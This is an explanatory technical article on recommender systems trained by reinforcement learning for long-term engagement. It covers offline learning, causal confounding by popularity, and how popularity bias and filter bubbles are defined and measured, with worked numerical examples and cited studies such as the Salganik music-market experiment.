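# Popularity bias and filter bubbles in recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement

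## Recommendation as a decision made over many rounds

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. The items might be videos in a feed, podcasts on a home screen or products in a shop. Most recommenders predict how the user will respond to each item and show the items with the highest predictions. A newer approach uses reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the largest total reward over time. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that papers applying it to recommendation were few until 2017 and multiplied from 2018.

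*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of specialists from 15 online platforms, who agreed that platforms care most about long-term results, which ordinary product tests are too short to measure. Recommenders have two well-known faults, popularity bias and filter bubbles. Popularity bias means recommending popular items more than users' preferences for them warrant. A filter bubble forms when the recommender's own selections narrow what a user is shown. Training for long-term engagement could correct both faults, since bored users leave, but whether it does depends on what the system optimises and on the data it learns from.

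### One session, step by step

A commuter opens a short-video app. The app plays a prank clip, and the commuter watches all 40 seconds of it. The app then plays a guitar lesson, which the commuter swipes away after 25 seconds. Another prank clip and a cooking video follow, and the commuter closes the app at the next stop. After each video, the system records the commuter's response and uses all the responses so far to choose the next video.

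Reinforcement learning describes such a session as a Markov decision process. The *state* is everything the system has on record about the user. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019), it starts as information about the user, and each round adds an entry with the item, the response, and the time spent. The *action* is the choice of the next item. The *reward* is a number the designers assign to the response. For a music feed, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) gives one point for a like and up to a tenth of a point for the share of the track the user heard. The *transition* is the step from one state to the next, which is uncertain because nobody knows in advance how the user will respond. The *policy*, written π, is the recommender's rule for choosing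 the next item given the state.

"Markov" adds the condition that, once the present state and action are known, the earlier history does not help predict what comes next. This is a strong assumption to make about people. Between two rounds the record grows, but the commuter's tastes may also have changed slightly, perhaps toward guitar or away from pranks, and the system observes only the record.

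The policy's action can be a set of ranking weights instead of a single video. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023), the policy chooses eight weights for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Separate models predict watch time, likes, follows and so on for each candidate video. The system uses the weights to combine these predictions into one score per video, and the app shows the six videos with the highest scores.

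What the policy has to maximise is the cumulative reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, $T$ is the last round, and the expectation averages over all the ways a session could go under policy π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rounds count. At γ = 0 only the next response matters. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten rounds away counts for about 35% of its value, and at γ = 1 it counts in full.

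### Three rounds with numbers

Suppose the commuter has time for three videos, and the reward is seconds watched. The commuter watches a first prank clip for 40 seconds, a second for 30 and a third for 20. The guitar lessons are a series, and the commuter watches the first for 25 seconds, the second for 45 and the third for 50, because by then the commuter is following along. A recommender that always shows the video with the highest immediate reward starts with a prank clip (40 against 25), shows another (30 against 25), and only then shows a lesson (25 against 20). The invented figures below compare that order with two others.

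| Order | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Sum at γ = 1 | Sum at γ = 0.9 | Sum at γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank, prank, lesson | 40 | 30 | 25 | 95 | 87.3 | 56.0 |
| Prank, lesson, lesson | 40 | 25 | 45 | 110 | 99.0 | 57.2 |
| Lesson, lesson, lesson | 25 | 45 | 50 | 120 | 106.0 | 51.0 |

The worst opening move begins the best sequence only if the discount factor is above about 0.65. Below that, the prank clip is again the right opening. A system can therefore use reinforcement learning and still be short-sighted. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, point out that one earlier news recommender used a discount factor of 0.4 and Zou and colleagues' product feed used 0.9, both of which limit the optimisation to a short run of recommendations.

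### From click prediction to long-term value

Each training example for an ordinary click predictor consists of one past display and the user's response to it, and excludes anything that happened afterwards. Learning over many rounds also requires a forecast of what follows. This is usually a value function, $Q(s,a)$, which gives the expected cumulative reward from showing item $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on.

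The podcast recommender that Maystre and colleagues built at Spotify shows how small the change can be. The old system ranked shows the user had never tried by the probability that the user would start listening. The new one multiplies that probability by a second estimate:

$$Q = P(\text{user tries the show} \mid \text{shown}) \times (1 + \text{expected days of return})$$

A show with a 10% chance of a first listen and two expected return days scores 0.3. A show with a 6% chance and nine expected return days scores 0.6, so it ranks higher. To estimate return days, the team took users who had discovered each show more than 60 days earlier and counted the days they came back to it in the 59 days after discovery.

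In a one-week test on a home-screen banner, Spotify randomly assigned users to the old rule or to one of three long-term rules. All four rules picked the same show for about 37% of users. Among the rest, the personalised long-term rule produced fewer first listens than the old one, but 81% more minutes spent on the recommended show over 60 days. That gain may overstate the effect on total listening, because minutes on one show may replace minutes on another. A nine-week test on a shelf of podcast suggestions gives better evidence of an overall increase, since total podcast listening in the eighth week rose by 1.7%. Spotify now uses the method in production.

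Optimizing over many rounds is established practice at other platforms too, though full reinforcement learning is less common. Kuaishou launched its system to reduce the time until users next open the app. Compared with a conventional search for good ranking weights, it raised how often users opened the app by 0.45% and the number of daily users by 0.2% after about a hundred days. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, credits each recommendation with the discounted sum of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow in the same session. Adding the download and screenshot rewards to the home feed raised sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36%. The ranking model learns to predict the discounted sum by ordinary supervised training, so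 this is not strictly reinforcement learning. Pinterest chose supervised training because reinforcement learning is hard to train and deploy.

### Learning from records of past choices

Standard reinforcement learning improves a policy by trying it out. On a live platform, early trials would give real people bad recommendations, and Zou and colleagues call building a recommender this way prohibitively expensive because it would need so many trials. Companies also have enormous logs of what earlier recommenders showed and how users responded. For these reasons, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, consider recommendation particularly well suited to offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded interactions without trying it on live users.

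Learning from logs is difficult because they record the consequences of another policy's choices. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the task as answering "what if" questions about what would have happened if the system had acted differently. A policy that acts differently also leads users into states that the logs seldom contain, where it makes more mistakes. The tutorial gives a bound for the favourable case in which the data include the correct action for every recorded state. If the learned policy errs with probability ε on familiar states, the number of mistakes over $H$ rounds can grow as $H^2\varepsilon$. With fresh data from the policy's own behaviour, it grows only as $H\varepsilon$. For a 1% error rate and 20 rounds, these expressions equal 4 and 0.2.

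There are three main ways to go about it. The first reweights the logged choices. Write $\pi_\beta$ for the logging policy, the earlier recommender whose choices produced the data. Each recorded session gets the weight

$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

so that sessions the new policy would have produced more often count for more. The denominator is the propensity, the probability that the logging policy would show that item to that user. If the old system showed the guitar lesson one time in ten and the new one would show it every second time, the weight for that round is 5. On average the correction is exact, provided that the propensities are known and the old policy gave some chance to everything the new one might do. But the weights multiply. Three such rounds give 125 and ten give nearly ten million, so a handful of sessions can dominate the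 estimate. Practitioners therefore cap the weights or multiply only a few of them, which reduces the variance at the price of some bias.

Value learning, the second way, estimates $Q$ directly. It rests on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action by the values of the actions available afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In the three-round example at γ = 0.9, the second lesson is worth 45 + 0.9 × 50 = 90, so opening with a lesson is worth 25 + 0.9 × 90 = 106, as in the table. The algorithm can work backwards in this way through fragments of many different sessions, without needing one session that shows the whole sequence. Its weak point is the maximum. That term ranges over every available item, including those the logs hardly cover, and it picks out whichever estimate happens to be too high.

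The third way is to train the policy against a user model, which is fitted to logs and stands in for the user by predicting their responses. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) turns a platform's existing response predictor into a simulator. In each round, the policy proposes a video, the predictor supplies a response, and the simulator adds both to the state. The reward is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of each kind of response. In live tests on a video platform, the resulting policy raised the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. Ben Ayed and colleagues count it as an advantage that this reward keeps the policy close to what the existing model already favours, but it also passes the existing model's errors on to the policy.

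These methods are often used together. For instance, Matveev and colleagues train by reweighting and evaluate the result with a user model, both offline.

### Seeing and doing

A "what if" question is about causes, but logs alone contain only correlations. Sigerson and colleagues give an everyday reason why correlation and causation differ. People who use a platform heavily this week are more likely to be there months later, partly because they have free time.

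A causal graph shows the problem, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. One arrow runs from free time to watching today, and another from free time to returning next month. The question is whether a third arrow runs from watching to returning. Free time is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect and so distorts the link seen in the data.

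Suppose a platform has 200 users, half with plenty of free time and half with little. Today, 80 of the first group and 20 of the second watch for an hour. If watching has no effect, and 90% of the first group and 30% of the second return next month regardless, then 78 of the 100 users who watched for an hour return, compared with 42 of the 100 who didn't. An analyst who sees only the log might conclude that an hour of watching nearly doubles the chance of return. But 60% of the 200 users would return whether the platform made them all watch for an hour or stopped them all from watching.

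The notation do(·) marks this difference. $P(\text{return} \mid \text{hour})$ is 0.78, the rate among people who happened to watch for an hour. $P(\text{return} \mid do(\text{hour}))$ is 0.60, the rate after an intervention that sets the variable by choice. A randomised experiment measures the second quantity directly, because a coin toss decides who gets the treatment and free time has no say in it. Without an experiment, an analyst who has recorded the confounder can compare like with like and then average over the groups:

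$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

With free time as $z$, this gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. The formula holds only if $z$ accounts for all the confounding, and platforms do not record how much free time people have. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the audio service Pandora in which various statistical corrections often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. Recommending an item is also an intervention, and the item's popularity can be a confounder in recommendation logs, as free time is here.

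### Engagement and satisfaction

So far we have taken the reward as given, but a platform can measure only engagement (plays, likes, skips, minutes, the hours until the next visit) and has to infer satisfaction from it. *SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of video search at Kuaishou, treats clicks as a sign of only superficial engagement and builds a satisfaction score from three other signals. The score is zero if the user promptly rephrases the query, which suggests that the results were poor. Otherwise, it is higher when the next search comes sooner and when the user returns the following day. Very active users have short gaps between searches anyway, so the score compares each gap with that user's usual one. This is sensible but still an inference, because a person who found exactly what they were looking for may have no reason to search again soon.

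The choice of signal can change the conclusion. Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour on a single day that preceded a move from rare to regular use of Pinterest. Clicks on images were associated with a higher chance of this move, but with a lower chance once the team adjusted for how many images each person had seen. Saves were associated with a higher chance in both analyses. These are associations in logs, so they are open to the same doubts as the free-time example.

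Short-term and long-term results conflict less often than the three-round table might suggest. The specialists whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted agreed that an effect seen early in an experiment seldom changes sign later. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The exceptions tend to involve content quality. Facebook once removed several quality signals, including its clickbait penalty, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than everybody else.

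## Popularity bias and filter bubbles are different kinds of narrowing

A recommender can narrow what people see in two ways. It can steer most users to the same few items, which is the usual result of popularity bias, or it can confine each user to a small part of the catalogue, which is a filter bubble. The two often occur together, but either can exist without the other, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

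### What counts as popularity bias

Researchers define popularity bias differently. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed 123 papers in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* and found that some treat any emphasis on popular items as bias, while others call it bias only when a system recommends popular items more often than their popularity warrants. The second definition is hard to apply. If a system shows everyone only best-sellers, for example, it is unclear how often their popularity would warrant showing them. Klimashevskaia and colleagues propose using the term when the focus on popular items limits the system's value or harms somebody involved. This fits the ordinary meaning of "bias", but a list of recommendations alone is not enough to measure it.

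Another standard of comparison is how much each user wants popular items. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, take this view and compare the popularity of the recommended items with the popularity of the items the user chose in the past. A simple version of the comparison is

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{average popularity of recommended items} - \text{average popularity of past choices}}{\text{average popularity of past choices}}$$

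Suppose the videos on a list average 20,000 views. For a user whose past choices average 10,000 views, the lift is +1, so the list is too mainstream. For a user whose past choices average 40,000 views, the lift is −0.5, so the same list is too obscure. Lichtenberg and colleagues criticize this formula, partly because one very popular video can greatly change the average view count, and partly because a list twice as popular as the user's past choices scores +1 while a list half as popular scores only −0.5. A more basic weakness is that users made many of their past choices from what earlier recommenders showed them, so the history is an imperfect record of preference.

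### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and overexposure

The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" and used it as the title of a 2011 book. He worried more about knowledge and opinion than about entertainment. *CIRS* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) quotes the book's description of personalisation as "a kind of invisible autopropaganda, indoctrinating us with our own ideas". On this account, people inside a bubble do not notice it and rather like being in it. A user study in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2026) found that a more transparent news recommender helped readers realise they were in a bubble, but its effect on what they read varied with their preferences.

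Most technical work uses a simpler concept of the filter bubble. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) define it as a recommender's selection of limited content for its users. They use "echo chamber" only for cases where repeated exposure to an item or category strengthens or weakens a user's interest in it. "Echo chamber" had earlier referred to political beliefs that harden as people hear similar opinions.

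A short-video app that plays the commuter nothing but prank clips creates a filter bubble, even if the commuter's tastes never change. An echo chamber forms when the clips make the commuter fonder of pranks, which could happen even if a friend had picked the clips. Jiang and colleagues isolate this second effect by modelling a system that shows one item repeatedly, and they prove that interest can then drift to extremes.

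Not everyone uses the terms this way. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) simulated film recommendations and called the shrinking variety an echo chamber. But their simulated users always gave exactly the rating the system had predicted, so the simulation had no separate model of changing taste. They had measured a filter bubble, as Jiang and colleagues define the term.

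*CIRS* measures filter bubbles through a proxy, overexposure, which means showing a user so many similar items in a short time that satisfaction with them falls. Gao and colleagues chose this proxy because they see over-exploitation of known interests as the main cause of filter bubbles. They also object that recommenders usually assume someone who likes dance songs will enjoy the thirtieth in a row as much as the first. The proxy suits reinforcement learning because boredom lowers later rewards.

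This definition of overexposure leaves out filter bubbles that don't bore the user, including the comfortable kind Pariser described. It excludes a reader who contentedly reads one side of a political argument for years, and a viewer whose feed only rotates among the same five hobbies.

### Four feeds and five measures

Suppose a catalogue has 16 videos, four each about pranks, cooking, guitar and chess, and the platform recommends four videos to each of four users. Two common measures describe how widely the recommendations spread. The number of distinct top-ranked items is the number of different videos ranked first for at least one user. Catalogue coverage is the share of the catalogue shown to at least one user. As *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) notes, coverage counts an item even if the system recommends it only once, so it can be high while exposure is very unequal.

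The Gini coefficient measures that inequality. With $n$ items, $s_i$ for the number of users who see item $i$, and $\bar{s}$ for the average of these numbers, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |s_i - s_j|}{2n^2\bar{s}}$$

The Gini coefficient G equals 0 when all items get the same exposure and approaches 1 when a single item in a large catalogue gets all of it. If all four users see the same four videos from a catalogue of 16, those videos have four exposures each and the other twelve have none. The numerator is then 2 × 4 × 12 × 4 = 384, the denominator is 2 × 256 × 1 = 512, and G is 0.75.

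The other two measures come from *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The repeat rate divides the number of videos a user watches in a day by the number of different categories among them. The example applies it to the four recommended videos. Majority category domination is the share of recommendations that fall into the dominant categories, which are the most popular categories in the training data, counted from the top until they cover 80% of the items. In the paper's two Kuaishou datasets, this took 12 of 31 categories and 13 of 46. For the example, suppose that the training data consist of 50 prank, 30 cooking, 15 guitar and 5 chess videos, so that pranks and cooking are the dominant categories.

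| What the four users see | Distinct top-ranked items | Catalogue coverage | Gini coefficient | Repeat rate | Majority category domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same varied list (one video per category) | 1 | 25% | 0.75 | 1 | 50% |
| Different narrow lists (one category per user) | 4 | 100% | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| The same narrow list (four prank clips) | 1 | 25% | 0.75 | 4 | 100% |
| Different varied lists (one video per category) | 4 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 50% |

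If the platform replaces the same varied list for everyone with different narrow lists, coverage rises from 25% to 100% and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.75 to 0. A team that watched only these numbers would report a success, even though each user now sees one category instead of four. The repeat rate reflects this change but doesn't measure whether users all see the same thing. The narrow lists are filter bubbles if the recommender, rather than the user, is responsible for them. The shared varied list may also involve popularity bias, but the table doesn't show what users would have preferred, so we can't determine this from the table.

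Majority category domination measures something different from the other four metrics. If the shared narrow list had four chess videos instead of the prank clips, domination would drop from 100% to zero and the other four numbers would stay the same, so a feed can score low without being varied. A policy that copied the mix of categories in the training data would score about 80%, so zero is also not the natural benchmark.

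In simulated tests by Gao and colleagues (2023), sessions ended when a policy repeated a category too soon. Sessions averaged 16.7 rounds under a policy that drew 21.5% of its recommendations from the dominant categories, and 26.7 rounds under one that drew 37.9% from them. The policy that relied less on popular categories was apparently worse at avoiding repetition for the individual user.

The repeat rate has a blind spot of its own, because it counts categories without regard to their shares. A user who sees 17 prank clips and one video from each of three other categories has a repeat rate of 5, and so does a user who sees five from each. Category entropy separates them:

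$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of category $c$ in the user's list. The first user's feed has an entropy of about 0.85 and the second user's has 2. Both measures still depend on how finely the platform divides its catalogue, since a feed of guitar lessons and piano lessons is varied if these are two categories and narrow if both count as music.

### Homogenisation

Homogenisation means that different users see or consume increasingly similar items. The simplest measure divides the number of items on both of two users' lists by the number on at least one of them, then averages this ratio over all pairs of users. In a large catalogue, this overlap does not always rise and fall with the Gini coefficient.

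In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated about 19,000 shoppers choosing among 11,924 toys and games. In each of 15 cycles, each of four recommenders showed every shopper five items, a language model picked one for the shopper, and the recommender retrained on the results. At the end, one of the four, TIGER, had both the most unequal exposure (a Gini coefficient of 0.970) and the least overlap between users (0.014).

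A rough calculation shows how exposure can be concentrated on a few toys even when users see different lists. If 3% of the toys, about 358, shared all the exposure equally, the Gini coefficient would be 0.97 and the other 97% would never be shown. But if each user got a random list of five from these 358 toys, two users would have only 0.07 items in common on average.

Another recommender in the same simulation, OneRec, kept the entropy of users' lists at about 1.5 times its starting value in the finest categories, while its Gini coefficient rose from 0.903 to 0.916. Each user saw more variety, but exposure became slightly more concentrated overall. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not calibrate the artificial shoppers against real ones. Their results therefore show that individual variety and overall concentration can rise together, but not how often this happens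 on real platforms.

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) simulates a market to study what users consume. Each of 1,000 users picks one new item in each of 100 rounds. Each item has a quality and a genre, and each user has a favourite genre, all expressed as numbers. A user's enjoyment of an item is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's favourite. Users have only noisy estimates of both, so they also rely on signals from the recommender, such as how many people have already consumed the item.

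The analysis rests on two quantities. Inter-user diversity is the variance, across users, of the average genre each one consumes. Intra-user diversity is the variance of genres within one user's consumption, averaged over all users. Anwar and colleagues then define

$$\text{filter bubble effect} = \frac{\text{inter}}{\text{intra}}, \qquad \text{homogeneity} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{inter}^2 + \text{intra}^2}}$$

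Compared with no recommendations, recommenders based on past consumption greatly reduced inter-user diversity but left intra-user diversity nearly unchanged, so the filter bubble effect weakened and homogeneity rose. Most simulated users have tastes near the middle of the range, so items there are consumed the most, and the recommender promotes them further. Users with unusual tastes drift towards the mainstream, and on average the range of what people consume shifts without getting wider.

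Anwar and colleagues also tried a recommender that compares each item's popularity only with that of other items in its genre. It too made users' consumption more alike, but it also widened the range of items each user consumed. So a weaker bubble effect can mean that each user gets more variety, or only that users consume more similar items.

However, the formulas can give the same homogeneity for both kinds of narrowing. Suppose that the four categories from the table are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the genre scale, and that users watch everything they are shown. If all users get the same varied list, inter-user diversity is 0 and intra-user diversity is 1.25. If they get different narrow lists, the two values are reversed. Homogeneity is 0.8 in both cases, although users watch identical videos in the first and have no videos in common in the second.

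If everyone watches the same narrow list, both diversities are zero and the filter bubble effect is undefined. If that list varies even slightly in genre, the effect is zero, implying no bubble, even though everyone watches almost nothing but pranks. The simulated users can choose any item they have not yet consumed, so the recommender influences their choices without limiting them. A bubble in this model is a pattern of consumption, whereas for Jiang and colleagues it is a restriction on what the system shows.

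### Getting out of a bubble

Diversity measures cannot distinguish a viewer who wants only chess from one who is curious about other topics but is shown only chess, because their feeds could be identical. Newer work therefore examines what happens when a user tries to see something different.

In an early attempt to escape a filter bubble, Noordeh and colleagues used their film simulation to search for changes to one user's ratings that would make the recommendations more varied. They tried optimisation algorithms and simple tricks, such as giving high ratings to random films or to films far from the user's history, but none raised variety significantly. They concluded that escape was infeasible, though a failed search does not prove that no solution exists.

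Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, turned the idea into a score, Bubble Escape Potential. They had language models play 200 users twice over eight rounds, once with instructions to explore beyond their tastes and once with instructions to rely on the recommender. The score is

$$\text{BEP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\text{categories shown to exploring users in round } t}{\text{categories shown to passive users in round } t}$$

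where each count is summed over users. A higher score means that exploring pays off more. On film data, an accurate recommender scored 1.24 and a random one scored 1.35. Across the systems that Feng and colleagues tested, better predictions generally went with lower scores.

Random recommendations should score about 1, because a recommender that ignores its users' behaviour should show both groups equal variety, but they scored higher. A likely reason is that Feng and colleagues also set the exploring users to be more active, so those users may have looked through more pages of recommendations. The score would then partly measure how much users browsed instead of how the system responded to them.

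Feng and colleagues also report that replacing 30% of the recommendations with random items lowered the score, and they infer that mild randomness does not relieve filter bubbles. Some of the drop may occur because the score is a ratio. If exploring users see 12 categories and passive users see 8, the ratio is 1.5. If random items add four categories for each group, the ratio falls to 16/12, or 1.33, even though both groups see more categories than before.

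In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two artificial viewers on the recorded behaviour of two people and ran them on new accounts at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. After 800 interactions, the number of different categories in a window of 50 videos had fallen by 20% for one viewer and 40% for the other.

In a separate test on Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou, each viewer watched 400 videos normally, then another 400 while lingering on what it would normally skip and skipping what it would normally watch. Zhao and colleagues compared the mix of categories in the two phases using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no category in common. They call this measure Bubble Escape Potential as well, but its values are not comparable with the ratio that Feng and colleagues use. Values ranged from 0.11 on Douyin to 0.34 on Bilibili,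 which had the highest value for both viewers.

This is more direct evidence than a simulated platform can give, but two viewers are too few to rank the platforms. Zhao and colleagues also report no comparison run in which a viewer kept its habits for all 800 videos, so some of the change may be ordinary drift in the feed. The divergence measures any change in the mix, even from one narrow feed to another, so a user whose recommendations went from all pranks to all chess would get the maximum score of 1.

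## Popularity as a common cause of exposure and clicks

Diversity measures can show that a feed is narrow but do not explain how it became narrow. A common causal explanation is that recommenders show popular items more often, and that popularity itself makes people more likely to click on what they are shown. A popular item's click rate therefore overstates how well the item fits users' tastes. A recommender that relies on the click rate shows the item even more, and the extra clicks make it more popular still. This produces a Matthew effect, in which already popular items gain a growing share of recommendations.

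### The causal graph

*Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) draws this argument as a causal graph with four variables: the user (U), the item the system shows (I), whether the user clicks (C), and the item's popularity (Z). Arrows run from U and I to C, because a click depends on how well the item matches the user. Most recommenders model only these two arrows. The paper adds an arrow from Z to C, because many people follow the crowd, and another from Z to I, because recommenders trained on past clicks favour popular items. Popularity therefore confounds the effect of exposure on clicks, like free time in the earlier example of watching and returning.

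Clicks also raise an item's later popularity, but a causal graph cannot contain a loop, so this feedback has to run from one period to the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure popularity separately for each period, as the item's share of all clicks in that period. Their graph has no arrow from U to I, although a personalised recommender chooses items based on the user. Omitting this arrow is harmless if the system has recorded everything about users that affects both what it shows them and what they click. If it has not, users' unrecorded tastes are another confounder.

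Zhang and colleagues' data support the arrow from popularity to exposure. They used clicks on Kuaishou videos, film ratings from the review site Douban, and likes on a video platform run by Tencent. In each dataset, they sorted items by popularity and divided them into ten groups with the same number of interactions. A recommender that matched the proportions in the data would draw 10% of its recommendations from each group. A standard model drew the largest share from the most popular group, and the share fell almost in a straight line towards the least popular.

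The model used matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a list of numbers. It scores an item for a user by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training tends to give popular items larger numbers, so they score highly for everybody. Zhang and colleagues computed these recommendations from logs without showing them to anyone, but a live system of this kind would show them to users.

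### How the better item can look worse

Suppose a platform has shown each of two videos 1,000 times, partly in weeks when that video was popular and partly in weeks when it was not.

| | Shown while popular | Shown while not popular | Raw click rate | Rate with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 900 times, 20% clicked | 100 times, 10% clicked | 19% | 15% |
| Item B | 100 times, 26% clicked | 900 times, 16% clicked | 17% | 21% |

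The raw rates favour A, yet B did better both in popular weeks and in unpopular ones. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It can arise because the raw rate is a weighted average:

$$P(C \mid u,i) = \sum_z P(C \mid u,i,z)\,P(z \mid i)$$

The weight $P(z \mid i)$ is the share of item $i$'s displays at popularity level $z$. Popular weeks get 90% of the weight in A's average but only 10% in B's. Giving both items the same weights, as in the adjustment for free time, makes the comparison fair. Half of the 2,000 displays took place in popular weeks, so each popularity level gets a weight of one half.

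In these figures, popularity adds ten percentage points to either video's click rate. On average, A received nine of those points and B received one. This eight-point advantage outweighs B's six-point lead in fit, so A's average click rate is two points higher.

A recommender that ranks by the raw rates will now favour A. If A is then always popular when it is shown, and B never is, their click rates in the new data will be 20% and 16%. A's apparent lead doubles, although neither video has changed. The new data also contain no displays of A while unpopular or of B while popular, so an analyst cannot separate fit from popularity using these data alone.

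The reversal requires popularity to affect both exposure and clicks. If it did not affect clicks, A's click rate might be 10% and B's 16% every week, and the raw rates would rank the videos correctly however unequal their exposure. But unequal exposure can still bias the many recommenders that learn from clicks alone rather than clicks per display. The standard model in Zhang and colleagues' tests learns to score items a user clicked above items the same user did not click, including items the user never saw. If two videos have the same 20% click rate but one has 900 displays and the other 100, the log contains 180 clicks on one and 20 on the other. A model trained on this log tends to favour the more exposed video even if popularity has no effect on users' clicks.

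### An experiment with a music market

It is hard to tell from logs alone whether popularity itself attracts clicks, because popular items may simply be better. Taylor (2013), who co-authored an experiment on online ratings, gives the same reason for randomising the experiment: highly rated items could be high in quality, so further high ratings would prove nothing.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested the effect of popularity on a music website they built. The 14,341 participants, most recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly assigned 20% to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others joined one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times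 earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

In one experiment, 7,149 participants saw the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the other, with 7,192 participants, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, while the independent group saw the column in random order.

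Salganik and Watts (2009) report how often people in the eight worlds listened to songs of different popularity in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and list average Gini coefficients for the independent groups, which measure inequality in downloads per song.

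| | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Gini coefficient in the independent group | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The random-order experiment gives cleaner evidence that popularity attracts clicks, because a song's popularity did not affect its position. In the independent group, where nobody saw the download counts, people were no more likely to listen to popular songs than to others. The sorted column adds an effect of exposure. Krumme and colleagues found that people listened more to songs near the top of the column even when the order was random, so crowd-following alone cannot explain the jump from 20% to almost 50%. A recommender resembles the sorted column because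 it also gives popular items the best positions.

Different songs succeeded in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A later experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants also found that visible download counts made success more unequal and less predictable.

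Krumme and colleagues argue that popularity influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A simulation built on this assumption produced average Gini coefficients of 0.40 and 0.52 in the eight worlds, close to the observed 0.35 and 0.51. This evidence is indirect. In the later experiment, 19.3% of listens led to a download among people who saw the counts, compared with 14.3% in the independent group, which leaves some doubt about the assumption. The counts may have steered people to better songs or made the same songs seem better. If Krumme and colleagues are right, popularity distorts a reward based on clicks much more than one based on what people do after watching or listening.

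Researchers have also manipulated the popularity signal directly. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues with more than 100,000 comments on a website similar to Reddit. They randomly gave new comments a positive vote, a negative vote or no vote. The artificial positive vote made later positive votes more likely. The artificial negative vote attracted both more negative votes and more positive ones, and the two roughly cancelled out.

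In all these experiments, people could see a count or a score. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it. But in a video feed that plays automatically and hides its view counts, people learn what is popular only from other sources, so the effect on clicks may be weaker there.

### A feedback loop without a crowd

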